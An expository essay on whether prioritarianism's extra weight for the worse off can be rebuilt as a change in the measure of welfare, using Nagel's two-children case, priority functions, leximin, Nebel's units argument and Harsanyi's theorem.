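# Can priority for the worse off be built into the measure of welfare?

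## Welfare, priority and the renaming that raises the question

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in welfare counts for more, morally, the worse off the recipient is. Welfare here means how well a person's life as a whole goes for that person. The nearest rival view is utilitarianism, which holds that a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it, so the better of two outcomes is the one with more total welfare. Both are views about which outcomes are better. Neither implies that people must always bring about the best outcome they can, and a prioritarian might also believe in rights that sometimes forbid doing so.

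Utilitarianism and prioritarianism both need a welfare measure, written w, which is a rule that assigns a number to each person's welfare in each outcome. The number represents the person's welfare level, or how well off they are, and the difference between two numbers represents the size of a gain or loss. We can say that one person is worse off than another by comparing levels alone, but to say that one person stands to gain more than another, we also need to compare differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) points out that neither view is well defined without this information about differences.

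A prioritarian weights people's welfare before adding it up. If someone renames the weighted quantity "welfare" and adds it up without weights, the ranking of outcomes stays the same. A prioritarian and a utilitarian who measure welfare differently can therefore rank all outcomes the same way, which makes it hard to say what the prioritarian believes that the utilitarian denies.

### Nagel's two children

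The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined that he had two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. He could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Nagel supposed that the first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. He still thought it more urgent to help the second child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this.

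The philosopher Derek Parfit put numbers on the case in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture he gave at the University of Kansas in 1991. In the city, the first child is at 20 and the second at 10, written (20, 10). In the suburb, they are at (25, 9). The first child is therefore 5 units better off in the suburb, and the second is 1 unit better off in the city. Nobody else is affected.

Parfit warned that figures like these look more precise than the facts they stand for. But he insisted that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the person who gets it. Someone who rises from 99 to 100 benefits as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Without that assumption, he argued, nobody could ask whether a benefit would matter more if it went to someone worse off.

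A utilitarian moves to the suburb, because the total there is 34 against 30 in the city. Nagel called choosing the city egalitarian, and Parfit's main aim in the lecture was to separate two possible reasons for that choice. An egalitarian, in Parfit's sense, thinks it bad in itself that one child is worse off than the other. A prioritarian doesn't object to the gap, but thinks the second child's gain matters more because that child is badly off, and that it would matter just as much if there were no healthier sibling. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. The two views differ most clearly if the healthy child falls ill and becomes as badly off as the other. An egalitarian has to count the loss of inequality as in one way an improvement, while a prioritarian sees nothing good in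 the change.

The lecture started the philosophical debate, but economists had the idea earlier. According to the philosopher John Broome in *Lessons from economics*, it was popular enough among them to count as their standard account of the value of equality, and Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz state it explicitly in a 1980 textbook.

### Adding up weighted welfare

For an outcome x that contains N people, the utilitarian total is

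w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + w_N(x)

and the prioritarian total is

g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + … + g(w_N(x)).

Each side ranks outcomes by its own total. The priority function g is increasing, so more welfare always adds something, and strictly concave, so each further unit of welfare adds less than the one before. Here are the two moves under the plain sum and under three common choices of g.

| What goes into the sum | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better outcome |
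|---|---|---|---|
| w (the plain sum) | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| √w | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| ln w (the natural logarithm) | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| −1/w | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |

All three curves give priority to the worse-off child, but only −1/w gives enough to favor the city, so a prioritarian can still choose the suburb. The first child stands to gain five times as much as the second, so the city comes out ahead only if a unit of welfare between 9 and 10 weighs more than five times as much as an average unit between 20 and 25. It weighs about 1.5 times as much with the square root, 2.4 times with the logarithm and 5.6 times with −1/w, which is why the city wins so narrowly in the last row.

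Prioritarianism is a family of rankings, one for each choice of g. The legal scholar Matthew Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, treat this as an advantage, because a prioritarian can choose whatever degree of priority seems reasonable, from nearly none (utilitarianism) to nearly absolute priority for the worst off. Parfit had offered no formula and thought people must use their judgement about how large a benefit to the better off would outweigh a smaller one to the worse off.

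Every member of the family shares the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them and affects nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four people with welfare levels (10, 2, 25, 5). Moving 3 units from the first person to the second gives (7, 5, 25, 5), which is better according to the principle. A utilitarian is indifferent, since the total is 42 both times.

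Nagel's case is not a transfer of this kind, because in the city the first child loses 5 units and the second gains only 1. A transfer would take the children from (25, 9) to (24, 10), which every prioritarian must approve of. The principle does not determine whether the city is better, so that depends on the choice of g.

Utilitarians and prioritarians nevertheless disagree only about the Pigou-Dalton principle. Both hold that only people's welfare matters to the ranking, that more of it is better, and that it makes no difference which people occupy which levels. They also agree that a small enough change in everyone's welfare cannot turn a better outcome into a worse one, and that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the welfare of people whom the choice leaves unaffected (separability). Any ranking that meets all these conditions and Pigou-Dalton must be prioritarian. Pigou-Dalton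 is the only one of these conditions that requires comparing the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss. The others would make sense even if a welfare measure gave only levels, so the disagreement between the two views rests entirely on welfare differences.

### Welfare is not money

Priority in welfare is easily confused with the diminishing marginal utility of money, which means that a thousand pounds usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Because the poor person's gain in welfare is larger, a utilitarian distributing money will often favour the poor without needing a priority function. Parfit added a second claim, that welfare itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance". On the prioritarian view, moving money from rich to poor produces a larger benefit, and each unit of that benefit also counts for more.

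The claim that money brings smaller benefits to people who are better off is an empirical generalisation, and it has exceptions. Parfit thought it plausible that people with certain mental illnesses get less out of each unit of resources, although they are worse off than most. Utilitarians would have to give such people fewer resources. A prioritarian can say that the smaller benefit still matters more because it goes to someone worse off. This is a moral claim, so evidence about how much people gain from resources could not refute it.

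Richard Arneson's *Prioritarianism* gives an example of this exception. Dolores has been homeless on and off for much of her adult life and mentally ill since adolescence. Felicity is rich, loved and successful, and owns about a hundred yachts. A passer-by has one bowl of gelato to give away. Dolores has bad teeth and would probably drop the bowl, so she would gain one unit of welfare from it, while Felicity would gain three. Without the gelato, their lifetime welfare is 800 and 10,000 respectively. The diminishing benefit of resources gives no reason to choose Dolores, since she would benefit less, but Arneson would still give her the bowl. On his figures, even taking the square root of lifetime welfare favours Dolores, because her one unit would raise the result by 0.0177 and Felicity's three would raise it by 0.0150.

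Parfit's figures for the two children are also amounts of welfare. The numbers 20, 10, 25 and 9 already include any diminishing returns in how much a garden or a clinic improves a life. If the same gain in welfare still counts for less when it goes to the better-off child, the reason must be moral, unless the numbers are wrong.

### The renaming

Take the priority function that favoured the city, −1/w, and use it to define a new measure:

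w* = 100 − 1000/w.

The constants only make the numbers easier to read. Multiplying everyone's −1/w by 1,000 and adding 100 for each person cannot change which of two totals is higher, as long as the same people exist in both outcomes.

| | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, measured by w | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb, measured by w | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| City, measured by w* | 50 | 0 | 50 |
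| Suburb, measured by w* | 60 | −11.1 | 48.9 |

A utilitarian who accepts w* as the measure of welfare adds up the last two rows without any weights, gets 50 against 48.9, and chooses the city. The same reasoning applies to any priority function g, not just −1/w. If w* = g(w), the plain sum of w* is the weighted sum of w in different notation, so the two must rank all outcomes alike.

After the change, the first child is still better off in the suburb and the second in the city, and the second child is still worse off than the first wherever they live. (The −11.1 does not mean that the child's life has become bad, since the zero point came from the arbitrary 100.) But the sizes of the gains are different. On w, the first child gained 5 from the suburb and the second gained 1 from the city. On w*, they gain 10 and 11.1.

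This undoes the assumptions the example depended on. Nagel stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more, but on w* the healthy child gains less. A utilitarian and a prioritarian would now both choose the city, so the case no longer distinguishes their views. Parfit's units are no longer equal either, because a rise from 9 to 10 on the old measure is a gain of 11.1 on w*, while a rise from 99 to 100 is a gain of about 0.1. The Pigou-Dalton transfer from (25, 9) to (24, 10) also no longer moves a fixed amount. On w* the first child loses 1.7 and the second gains 11.1, so a utilitarian approves of the transfer because it increases total welfare.

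The redescription also works in reverse. Suppose w* is the true measure of welfare. Then the old utilitarian, who added up w and chose the suburb, was not neutral between the children. In terms of w*, the old measure is w = 1000/(100 − w*), whose graph gets steeper as w* increases, so adding up w gives extra weight to gains for the better off.

### Whether there is a fact about the size of gains

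The question is whether there is a fact about which comparison of gains is right, 5 against 1 or 10 against 11.1. If it is 5 against 1, a parent who moves to the city gives the smaller gain more weight and is a prioritarian. If it is 10 against 11.1, the same parent chooses the larger gain and may be a utilitarian. We cannot settle this from the parent's ranking of outcomes, which is the same on either description, so any evidence has to come from elsewhere.

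Choice under risk is an obvious place to look, because economists there already use a number that fixes the sizes of differences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among risky prospects obey certain axioms, outcomes can be assigned numbers so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected number, meaning the average weighted by probability. The same idea applies to what is good for a person. In that sense, von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility assigns each outcome a number so that the better of two risky prospects is the one with the higher expected number. Its unit and zero point are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences are not. If one gain is twice as large as another on one such scale, it is twice as large on all of them.

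This may not measure the two children's welfare, though it sounds like the kind of scale they need. Suppose a child faces an even chance of ending up at 10 or at 20, as measured by w. If vNM utility coincides with w, this gamble is just as good for the child as 15 for certain. If it coincides with w*, the gamble is only as good as 13⅓ for certain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow either. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1951 that their theorem gives the scale no special ethical significance, and Broome argues that many economists missed this because they used "utility" both for this number and for a person's good. Their agreement, up to the choice of unit and zero, is a separate claim, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Broome finds it implausible on its face because it implies that risk to a person's welfare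 is never itself bad for that person, though he thinks it has a theoretical defence.

Philosophers have answered the question about gains in three ways. Broome has argued that prioritarianism is not a genuine alternative to utilitarianism, because the extra weight on a gain at a low level means nothing beyond a judgement about how large that gain is. Adler replies that an account of welfare must first settle the sizes of gains independently of any moral ranking, and that a measure "rigged" to match a ranking, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's word, does not qualify. The third answer is that the dispute is verbal, since two people who agree about every outcome and differ only over whether the curve belongs under "welfare" or "priority" have no substantive disagreement.

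## Which weightings can be built in, and what the scale must fix

The renaming works because a priority function applies to each person separately. A child at level 10 gets the number g(10) however other people fare, so someone can plausibly call that number the child's own welfare. Some ways of favouring the worse off give each person a weight that depends on how other people fare, and no change of measure turns them into a plain sum.

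### Weights that depend on rank

A generalized-Gini ranking weights each person's welfare by their position in the order from worst off to best off. It multiplies the lowest welfare number by the largest weight, the next lowest by a smaller weight, and so on, then adds up the results. Here are four outcomes for three people, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Score |
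|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 70 | 3×50 + 2×70 + 1×100 = 390 |
| B | 54 | 90 | 70 | 3×54 + 2×70 + 1×90 = 392 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 10 | 3×10 + 2×50 + 1×100 = 230 |
| D | 54 | 90 | 10 | 3×10 + 2×54 + 1×90 = 228 |

B is better than A, but D is worse than C. In both comparisons the first person gains 4, the second loses 10 and the third is unaffected. In A and B the third person is at 70 and the first is the worst off, so the gain counts for 12 against a loss of 10. In C and D the third person is at 10 and the first is second from the bottom, so the same gain counts for 8 against the same loss of 10.

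Suppose there were a measure m whose plain sum gave this ranking. Since B is better than A,

m(54) + m(90) + m(70) > m(50) + m(100) + m(70).

The third person's term is the same on both sides, so m(54) + m(90) must be greater than m(50) + m(100). But C is better than D, and m(10) cancels in that comparison, so m(54) + m(90) must also be less than m(50) + m(100). No measure can satisfy both inequalities. Using a separate measure for each person doesn't help, because the third person's term still cancels.

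The cancelling happens in every plain sum, so any ranking that a utilitarian can reach by choosing a measure is separable. Rank weights violate separability. One could force the ranking into a sum by giving the first person 150 in outcome A and 100 in outcome C, but then the first person's number falls by a third because someone else is worse off. If that misfortune made the first person's life go worse, w would already include the effect.

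Whether a rank-weighted view counts as prioritarianism may depend on what "worse off" means. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, distinguishes two senses. People are worse off in the personal sense if someone else in the population fares better, and in the impersonal sense if they fare worse than they themselves would at a higher level. Parfit's comparison with altitude fits the impersonal sense. Lara Buchak favours the personal sense and calls her view relative prioritarianism. She thinks that how well a group fares depends more on its worse-off members than on its better-off ones, but she doesn't think inequality is bad in itself.

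The obvious objection is that the third person has nothing at stake, so it is odd for their level to settle what to do about the other two. Buchak replies that the third person belongs to the group whose overall good we are assessing. If we ask only what is better for the first two, the third person's level makes no difference. The drawback of her answer is that we must always say which group we mean, since an option that is better for a small group can be worse for a larger group that contains it.

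Enflo argues that prioritarians can use either kind of formula. If "prioritarian" is used that broadly, the renaming cannot show that priority in general is a choice of welfare measure. But the problem remains for anyone who accepts separability, as Parfit's version of the view seems to require, because their kind of priority can be built into a new measure. Rank weights do not remove the problem completely either. Someone could apply the weights 3, 2 and 1 to g(w) instead of w. Calling g(w) "welfare" would then remove the curve, as before, but leave the weights.

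### Absolute priority for the worst off

The leximin ranking compares two outcomes by their worst-off people. If those are equally well off, it compares the second worst off, and so on up. The first step comes from a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that we should judge a society by its most miserable citizen. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) places that rule at one extreme of a one-parameter family of rankings that also includes the plain sum. This suggests that a steep enough priority function might reproduce leximin.

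With a fixed population and finitely many welfare levels, it can. Suppose that there are ten people and that welfare takes only whole-number values from 1 to 20. Let m(w) = −10^(−w), so that levels 1, 2 and 3 get −0.1, −0.01 and −0.001. Raising one person from 1 to 2 adds 0.09 to the total. Bringing the other nine down to 2, from whatever height, costs less than 0.01 each and so less than 0.09 altogether. The same holds at every higher level with smaller numbers, so the plain sum of m agrees with leximin everywhere. (A larger population needs a base larger than 10.)

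Whether the sum of m agrees with leximin depends on the gaps between welfare levels. If welfare can also be 1.1, leximin ranks two people at 1.1 above one at 1 and one at 3. The totals of m are −0.159 and −0.101 respectively, so the sum ranks the second outcome higher. A steeper curve would match leximin in this case, but it would fail if welfare levels were divided finely enough.

If welfare varies continuously, no curve works. Suppose that it can take any value from 10 to 30 and that the sum of some measure m matches leximin for two people. Pick any two levels x and y, with x below y and y no higher than 20. Leximin puts (y, y) above (x, 30), so

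m(y) − m(x) > m(30) − m(y).

The right-hand side is at least d = m(30) − m(20), which is a fixed positive amount. Every rise in welfare between 10 and 20, however small, must therefore add more than d to m. But we can split the interval from 10 to 20 into a million rises, so m(20) − m(10) would have to be more than a million times d. We can also split it into any other number of rises, so m(20) − m(10) would have to be larger than every multiple of d, which is impossible for a finite number.

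Unlike rank weights, leximin is separable, but it violates continuity, the condition on small changes that utilitarians and prioritarians both accept. Under leximin, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2), but lowering the first person's welfare in (1, 3) by any amount makes it worse than (1, 2).

### Interval scales and ratio scales

Leximin uses only the order of welfare levels, so replacing everyone's w with g(w) leaves the ranking unchanged. In 1977 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that very few rankings have this property, a result Nebel (2023) restates in *Ethics without numbers*. Suppose a ranking is separable and impartial between people, and always counts an outcome as better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the ranking also stays the same under every increasing transformation of welfare, it must give absolute priority either to the worst-off person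 affected or to the best-off one. If rankings must respect such transformations whenever welfare has only levels, as is usually assumed, a milder form of priority needs a measure that fixes more than the order of levels.

An interval scale lets us compare differences. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as one from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. For a fixed population, an interval scale is enough to rank outcomes by total welfare, because changing the unit or zero point doesn't change the order of the totals. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a meaningful zero, so only the unit is arbitrary.

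Prioritarians mostly use one of two families of curves. The Atkinson family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, consists of powers of w:

g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1.

The three curves that the report applied to Nagel's children belong to it, apart from a constant factor, with γ equal to ½, 1 and 2. The city comes out ahead once γ passes about 1.88. The Kolm-Pollak family is exponential:

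g(w) = −e^(−λw), with λ positive.

With λ = 0.2, the city scores −0.154 and the suburb −0.172, so the city again ranks higher. The two curves give different rankings when we change the numbers.

| City and suburb | Better by −1/w | Better by −e^(−0.2w) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (20, 10) and (25, 9) | City | City |
| 20 added to each number: (40, 30) and (45, 29) | Suburb | City |
| Each number halved: (10, 5) and (12.5, 4.5) | City | Suburb |

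With −1/w, the relative weight of two people's small gains depends on the ratio between their levels. A small gain at 10 counts four times as much as one at 20, because the weight is inversely proportional to the square of the level. Adding 20 to both levels makes them 30 and 40, and the factor falls from four to about 1.8. Halving the original levels keeps their ratio the same, so the factor stays at four. With the exponential curve, the relative weight depends on the distance between levels. A gap of 10 makes the lower person's small gain count about 7.4 times as much, wherever the gap lies on the scale, but halving the gap reduces this to about 2.7.

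The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm illustrated a similar contrast with the settlement of the French strikes of May 1968, which raised everyone's pay by the same percentage. Labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 more, while executives on 800 got 100 more. The ratio between their incomes stayed the same, but the radicals felt cheated because the gap had widened.

An Atkinson prioritarian therefore needs to know where zero welfare is. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility does not fix this point, since its own zero is arbitrary, so the risk scale would not be enough even if Bernoulli's hypothesis were true. Surveys have the same problem. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) applies an Atkinson-type function to life satisfaction, assuming that the scores are cardinal (they measure differences) and comparable between people. With an exponent corresponding to γ = 1, an extra point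 for someone at 3 counts three times as much as one for someone at 9. If the survey had numbered every answer one higher, the extra point for the first person would count only 2.5 times as much, though the respondents' lives would be the same.

### The trouble with zero

Matthew Adler prefers the Atkinson family because of how he thinks welfare is measured. In his textbook *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019), he takes ratios of welfare to be meaningful but the unit to be arbitrary, so multiplying everyone's number by the same positive constant should not change the ranking. Among priority functions, only the Atkinson family meets this condition. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to traffic control. It measures each person's benefit as a reduction from a fixed maximum cost. If everyone's costs share a unit, requiring that the unit not matter, along with some standard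 conditions, again leads to the Atkinson form.

The natural zero for welfare is a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. Some lives may be worse than that, and so have negative welfare. The philosopher Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of Adler's book, argues that Atkinson curves fail for such lives. The square root and the logarithm have no real value for negative numbers. The curve −1/w gives a life at −2 a score of +0.5, which is higher than the score of any life worth living. With γ = 3, making a person with negative welfare even worse off raises the total.

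We could avoid negative numbers by setting zero at the worst level anyone might reach in the available options, but then adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others. Nebel gives an example. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either benefit both by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. Measured from where they are now, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and with the square root it is better to help both. If we add a third option that makes each of them 100 units worse off, the first two options, measured from that new low point, become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and it is better to help Bob alone.

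Nebel proves that the difficulty extends beyond Atkinson's formulas. If a priority function g is defined for both positive and negative welfare, multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number can change its rankings. To see why, we can shift g so that g(0) = 0 and find a level −v bad enough that one person at 1 and another at −v are together exactly as good as two people at 0. Then g(1) + g(−v) = 0. If doubling everyone's welfare never changed the ranking, g(2) + g(−2v) would also be 0. But because g is strictly concave, g(2) is less than twice g(1) and g(−2v) is less than twice g(−v), so their sum is below zero. A prioritarian who accepts that some lives are worth not living must give up either Adler's condition or one of the conditions that define prioritarianism.

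### Utils and shmutils

Nebel gives up Adler's condition. He agrees that the unit we use to measure welfare cannot matter, just as it cannot matter whether we weigh things in grams or kilograms. But he thinks the condition requires much more than this, because it treats welfare levels as bare numbers.

In the last row of the table above, the children's numbers are half what they were. This could mean that their lives are the same and we have started using a unit twice as large, so that 20 utils is now 10 shmutils. Or it could mean that the unit is the same and everyone's welfare really is half as great. A formula that takes in only numbers has to treat the two cases alike. The economist Amartya Sen noticed this in 1977. He thought it reasonable to require that the ranking stay the same when the unit changes, but quite restrictive to require that it stay the same when how well off everyone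 is really changes.

Nebel's remedy is to give the function quantities with units, as physicists do. Nobody can raise e to the power of 20 utils, so λ must have a unit too. In the example it is 0.2 per util, which we can also write as

g(w) = −e^(−w/L), where L = 5 utils.

The function gives the same ranking in shmutils as in utils, because L also halves, from 5 to 2.5. The first child's level in the city is 20 utils or 10 shmutils, which is 4 times L either way, so the city is still better. If everyone's welfare really halves, L is still 5 utils, so the child's 10 utils are 2 times L, and the suburb is better.

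Nebel compares this to trees that start at the same height and double every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, while Bob grows two trees for a year and nine months each. Bob's trees are taller on average, but Ann's would be if each tree grew for twelve times as long. The ranking changes because the law of growth contains a constant, one year per doubling, which stays the same when the actual growing times are multiplied by twelve. The change gives us no reason to think that time has a natural unit, or that it matters whether we count in months or years.

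If this is right, Adler's restriction no longer follows from the arbitrariness of the unit. Kolm-Pollak functions become available again, and with them a form of priority that covers lives below zero. So do views that single out some other level of welfare. Suppose the worse off have priority only when they are below 50. Then (45, 45) is better than (60, 30), but if everyone is twice as well off, (90, 90) and (120, 60) are equally good, since everyone is above 50. Adler's condition excludes this view on the grounds that it depends on the unit. But the threshold, 50 utils, is a level of welfare, and it stays the same level when expressed in a different unit.

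One objection is that the view must assume an absolute scale, on which each life has a single correct number, because L or the threshold is a special quantity. Nebel answers that the moral principle, not the measure of welfare, singles out L, just as the law of radioactive decay specifies a half-life for a substance without making it the natural unit of time. Even the choice of L is partly a matter of notation, since we could write the function with 2 or 10 in place of e and adjust L to match.

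Adler could also reply that the ratios between people's welfare levels are the only facts about those levels that matter, so halving everyone's welfare changes nothing relevant. Nebel allows that this may be true, but it would need a moral argument, because the arbitrariness of units doesn't imply it. He also concedes in *Ethics without numbers* that, all else equal, a theory that satisfies invariance conditions like Adler's is preferable to one that doesn't. A theory with an extra constant is less simple, and we have no independent way of finding out its value.

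Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, accept Sen's diagnosis but propose a different solution. They keep the numbers but attach a scale to them, and let the ranking rule vary with the scale. A threshold of 50 on one scale becomes 25 on a scale with units twice as large. Nebel objects that this gives up on a single rule for ranking distributions of welfare, whichever scale we use. In the case of the two children, the two proposals have much the same result. A change of unit alone cannot make moving to the suburb the better choice, but a real change in welfare might.

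### Choosing the function and the measure together

A prioritarian who names a curve but no measure hasn't said how much priority to give the worse off. Two people might both accept −1/w and disagree about the city because one sets zero at a neutral life and the other sets it 20 units lower. Different formulas can also express the same view. If we add 20 to every welfare number, −1/(w − 20) applied to the new numbers gives the original ranking. In general, if a new measure is v = aw + b, with a positive, then g((v − b)/a) ranks outcomes just as g(w) did. Nebel's constants make this adjustment automatically when only the unit changes.

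Replacing w with w* = g(w) isn't a change of scale like the change from utils to shmutils, although both adjust the function to compensate for the new measure, and here the adjusted function happens to be a straight line. Changing the unit and zero point, from w to aw + b, leaves the ratio of the children's gains at 5 to 1, while switching to w* makes it 10 to 11.1. The switch to w* would be a change of scale only if welfare had levels and no differences, because then any increasing function of w would measure it equally well. If there are facts about differences, w and w* cannot both be right, and someone who moves from one to the other has changed their mind about how much the children stand to gain.

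## The view that priority has no content apart from the measure

Anyone who says that the two children stand to gain 5 and 1, rather than 10 and 11.1, assumes that gains in welfare have sizes. Broome asks what determines those sizes. Parfit held that a rise from 9 to 10 is as large a gain as a rise from 99 to 100, and that it matters more. "As large as" cannot mean "as valuable as", because Parfit would then be claiming that two equally valuable gains are not equally valuable. So prioritarians need an account of size that doesn't depend on value. According to Broome, prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism only if there is some measure of a person's welfare other than what it contributes to the goodness of the outcome.

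Putting lives in order from worse to better does not provide such a measure. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) borrow the philosopher Hilary Greaves's analogy with boxes in a warehouse. We can find out which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through the door. But "twice the size" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. Similarly, we can know which of two lives is better without knowing how much better it is.

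### Sizes from risk

Broome suggests that one amount of welfare is larger than another if it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Weighing one child's gain against the other's would not help, since utilitarians and prioritarians disagree about how to do that. But we also weigh gains against losses when a single person faces a risk and nobody else's interests are involved.

Suppose the earlier gamble, an even chance of 10 or 20, is exactly as good for a child as 13⅓ for certain. Taking the gamble is equally likely to raise the child from 13⅓ to 20 or lower the child to 10. Since the gamble is as good as the certainty, the possible gain counts for as much as the possible loss, and on Broome's suggestion they are therefore the same size. The gain is 6⅔ and the loss 3⅓ when measured by w, but both are 25 when measured by w*, so w* is the right measure of welfare. If the gamble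 were instead worth 15 for certain, w would be the right measure. This method always gives vNM utility.

Broome calls this argument weak on its own. The gamble might be worth only 13⅓ because risk is bad for the child, rather than because the possible loss is larger than it looks. He asks us to suppose that how good a day is for someone depends on how many hours they spend thinking about philosophy. An hour for certain could well be better than an even chance of two hours or none, even though the hour they might gain is as long as the hour they might lose.

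Arrow had made a similar point with arithmetic. If a person maximises the expected value of some utility number, we could measure utility by the square of that number instead, and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of the square root of utility. The person's choices under risk fit both descriptions equally well.

### The theorem

Broome thinks a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 makes the case much stronger. Harsanyi stated it for preferences. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (1987), Broome reinterpreted it as a theorem about what is good for people. His *Weighing goods* (1991) gives an informal proof that needs only elementary algebra. The theorem has three premises.

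- For each person, the ordering of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ordering of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- Ex ante Pareto holds. A prospect that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else is better overall, and prospects that are equally good for each person are equally good overall.

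The axioms require, among other things, that one of any two prospects is at least as good as the other, and that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both never changes which is better. These premises imply that we can choose a vNM utility scale for each person so that the better of two prospects is always the one with the higher sum of expected utilities.

This is surprising, because none of the premises involves addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the addition comes from with an example in which fruit is divided between two people. Their proof works just as well for the children in Nagel's example.

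Suppose each child's life could go as badly as 5 or as well as 25. To find the utility of a level for a child, we take the gamble between 25 and 5 that is exactly as good for that child as having the level for certain. The utility is the chance of 25 in that gamble, so 5 has utility 0 and 25 has utility 1. We can score whole outcomes in the same way. The value V of an outcome is the chance of (25, 25) in the gamble between (25, 25) and (5, 5) that is exactly as good overall as having the outcome for certain, so V(5, 5) is 0 and V(25, 25) is 1.

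To find the value of the city, (20, 10), we compare two ways of tossing a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched toss | (20, 10) | (5, 5) |
| Split toss | (20, 5) | (5, 10) |

On either toss, the first child has an even chance of 20 or 5 and the second has an even chance of 10 or 5. The two tosses are therefore equally good for each child, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Since overall value obeys expected utility theory, the averages must be equal:

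½V(20, 10) + ½V(5, 5) = ½V(20, 5) + ½V(5, 10).

V(5, 5) is zero, so V(20, 10) = V(20, 5) + V(5, 10). This splits the value of the city into two parts, and in each part only one child is above the bottom level.

Each part depends on how good risky prospects are for that one child. Suppose that 20 for certain is as good for the first child as a 75 per cent chance of 25. If the second child is at 5 whatever happens, ex ante Pareto implies that (20, 5) for certain is as good overall as a 75 per cent chance of (25, 5), with (5, 5) otherwise. So V(20, 5) is 0.75 times V(25, 5). The same reasoning applies to the second child, and we get

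V(20, 10) = a·u₁(20) + b·u₂(10),

where u₁ and u₂ are the children's utilities, a is V(25, 5) and b is V(5, 25). The weights a and b are the same for every outcome. Because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, we can build the weights into the scales and have a plain sum. With more steps, the proof extends to any number of people.

The proof assumes that we can combine any level for one child with any level for the other, since otherwise (20, 5) and (5, 10) might not be possible outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless in ethics, where we can consider situations that will never arise. The result also holds in a version of expected utility theory that differs in several important respects from the ones economists commonly use, as Broome (1990) proves in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*.

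An egalitarian would object to treating the two tosses as equally good merely because each child's chances are the same. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, discusses an example of Broome's in which a coin decides how two people fare. In the first prospect, both get 2 if it lands heads and both get 1 if tails. In the second, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and the coin decides who gets which. Each person has an even chance of 2 or 1 in both prospects, but only the first guarantees equality, so an egalitarian should prefer it. A utilitarian or a prioritarian who adds up each person's separate contribution thinks the prospects are equally good.

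Broome therefore regards the theorem as by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism. If transfers from the better off to the worse off are improvements, as the Pigou-Dalton principle requires, the theorem implies that what makes them improvements cannot involve comparisons between people. But the theorem also makes it hard to say what prioritarians give priority to.

### What is left for the priority function

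A prioritarian ranks outcomes by the sum of g(w). According to the theorem, the sum of everyone's vNM utilities gives the overall ranking. If both children count equally and welfare varies continuously, the two sums can rank all outcomes the same way only if g(w) and vNM utility are the same curve, apart from the unit and zero point. The curve that determines how much priority the worse off get must therefore also determine how bad risk is for one person.

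Here are the children's utilities if vNM utility follows w, and if it follows −1/w, the priority function that favoured the city. A child's utility at a given level is the chance of getting 25 rather than 5 that makes a gamble between the two as good as having that level for certain.

| | Utility follows w | Utility follows −1/w |
|---|---|---|
| First child in the city, at 20 | 0.750 | 0.938 |
| Second child in the city, at 10 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
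| City total | 1.000 | 1.563 |
| First child in the suburb, at 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second child in the suburb, at 9 | 0.200 | 0.556 |
| Suburb total | 1.200 | 1.556 |

A parent who chooses the city by −1/w and accepts the premises must think that living at 10 for certain is as good for a child as a gamble with a 62.5 per cent chance of 25 and a 37.5 per cent chance of 5, which has an expected welfare of 17.5 as measured by w. So the parent has to be very averse to risk on behalf of either child, even if they meant only that the worse-off child comes first.

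In *General and Personal Good*, Broome (2015) describes the theorem as connecting prioritarianism with avoiding risk and utilitarianism with neutrality about risk. He finds this connection remarkable. Inequality raises questions of fairness because it involves weighing different people's interests, whereas a risk to one person doesn't.

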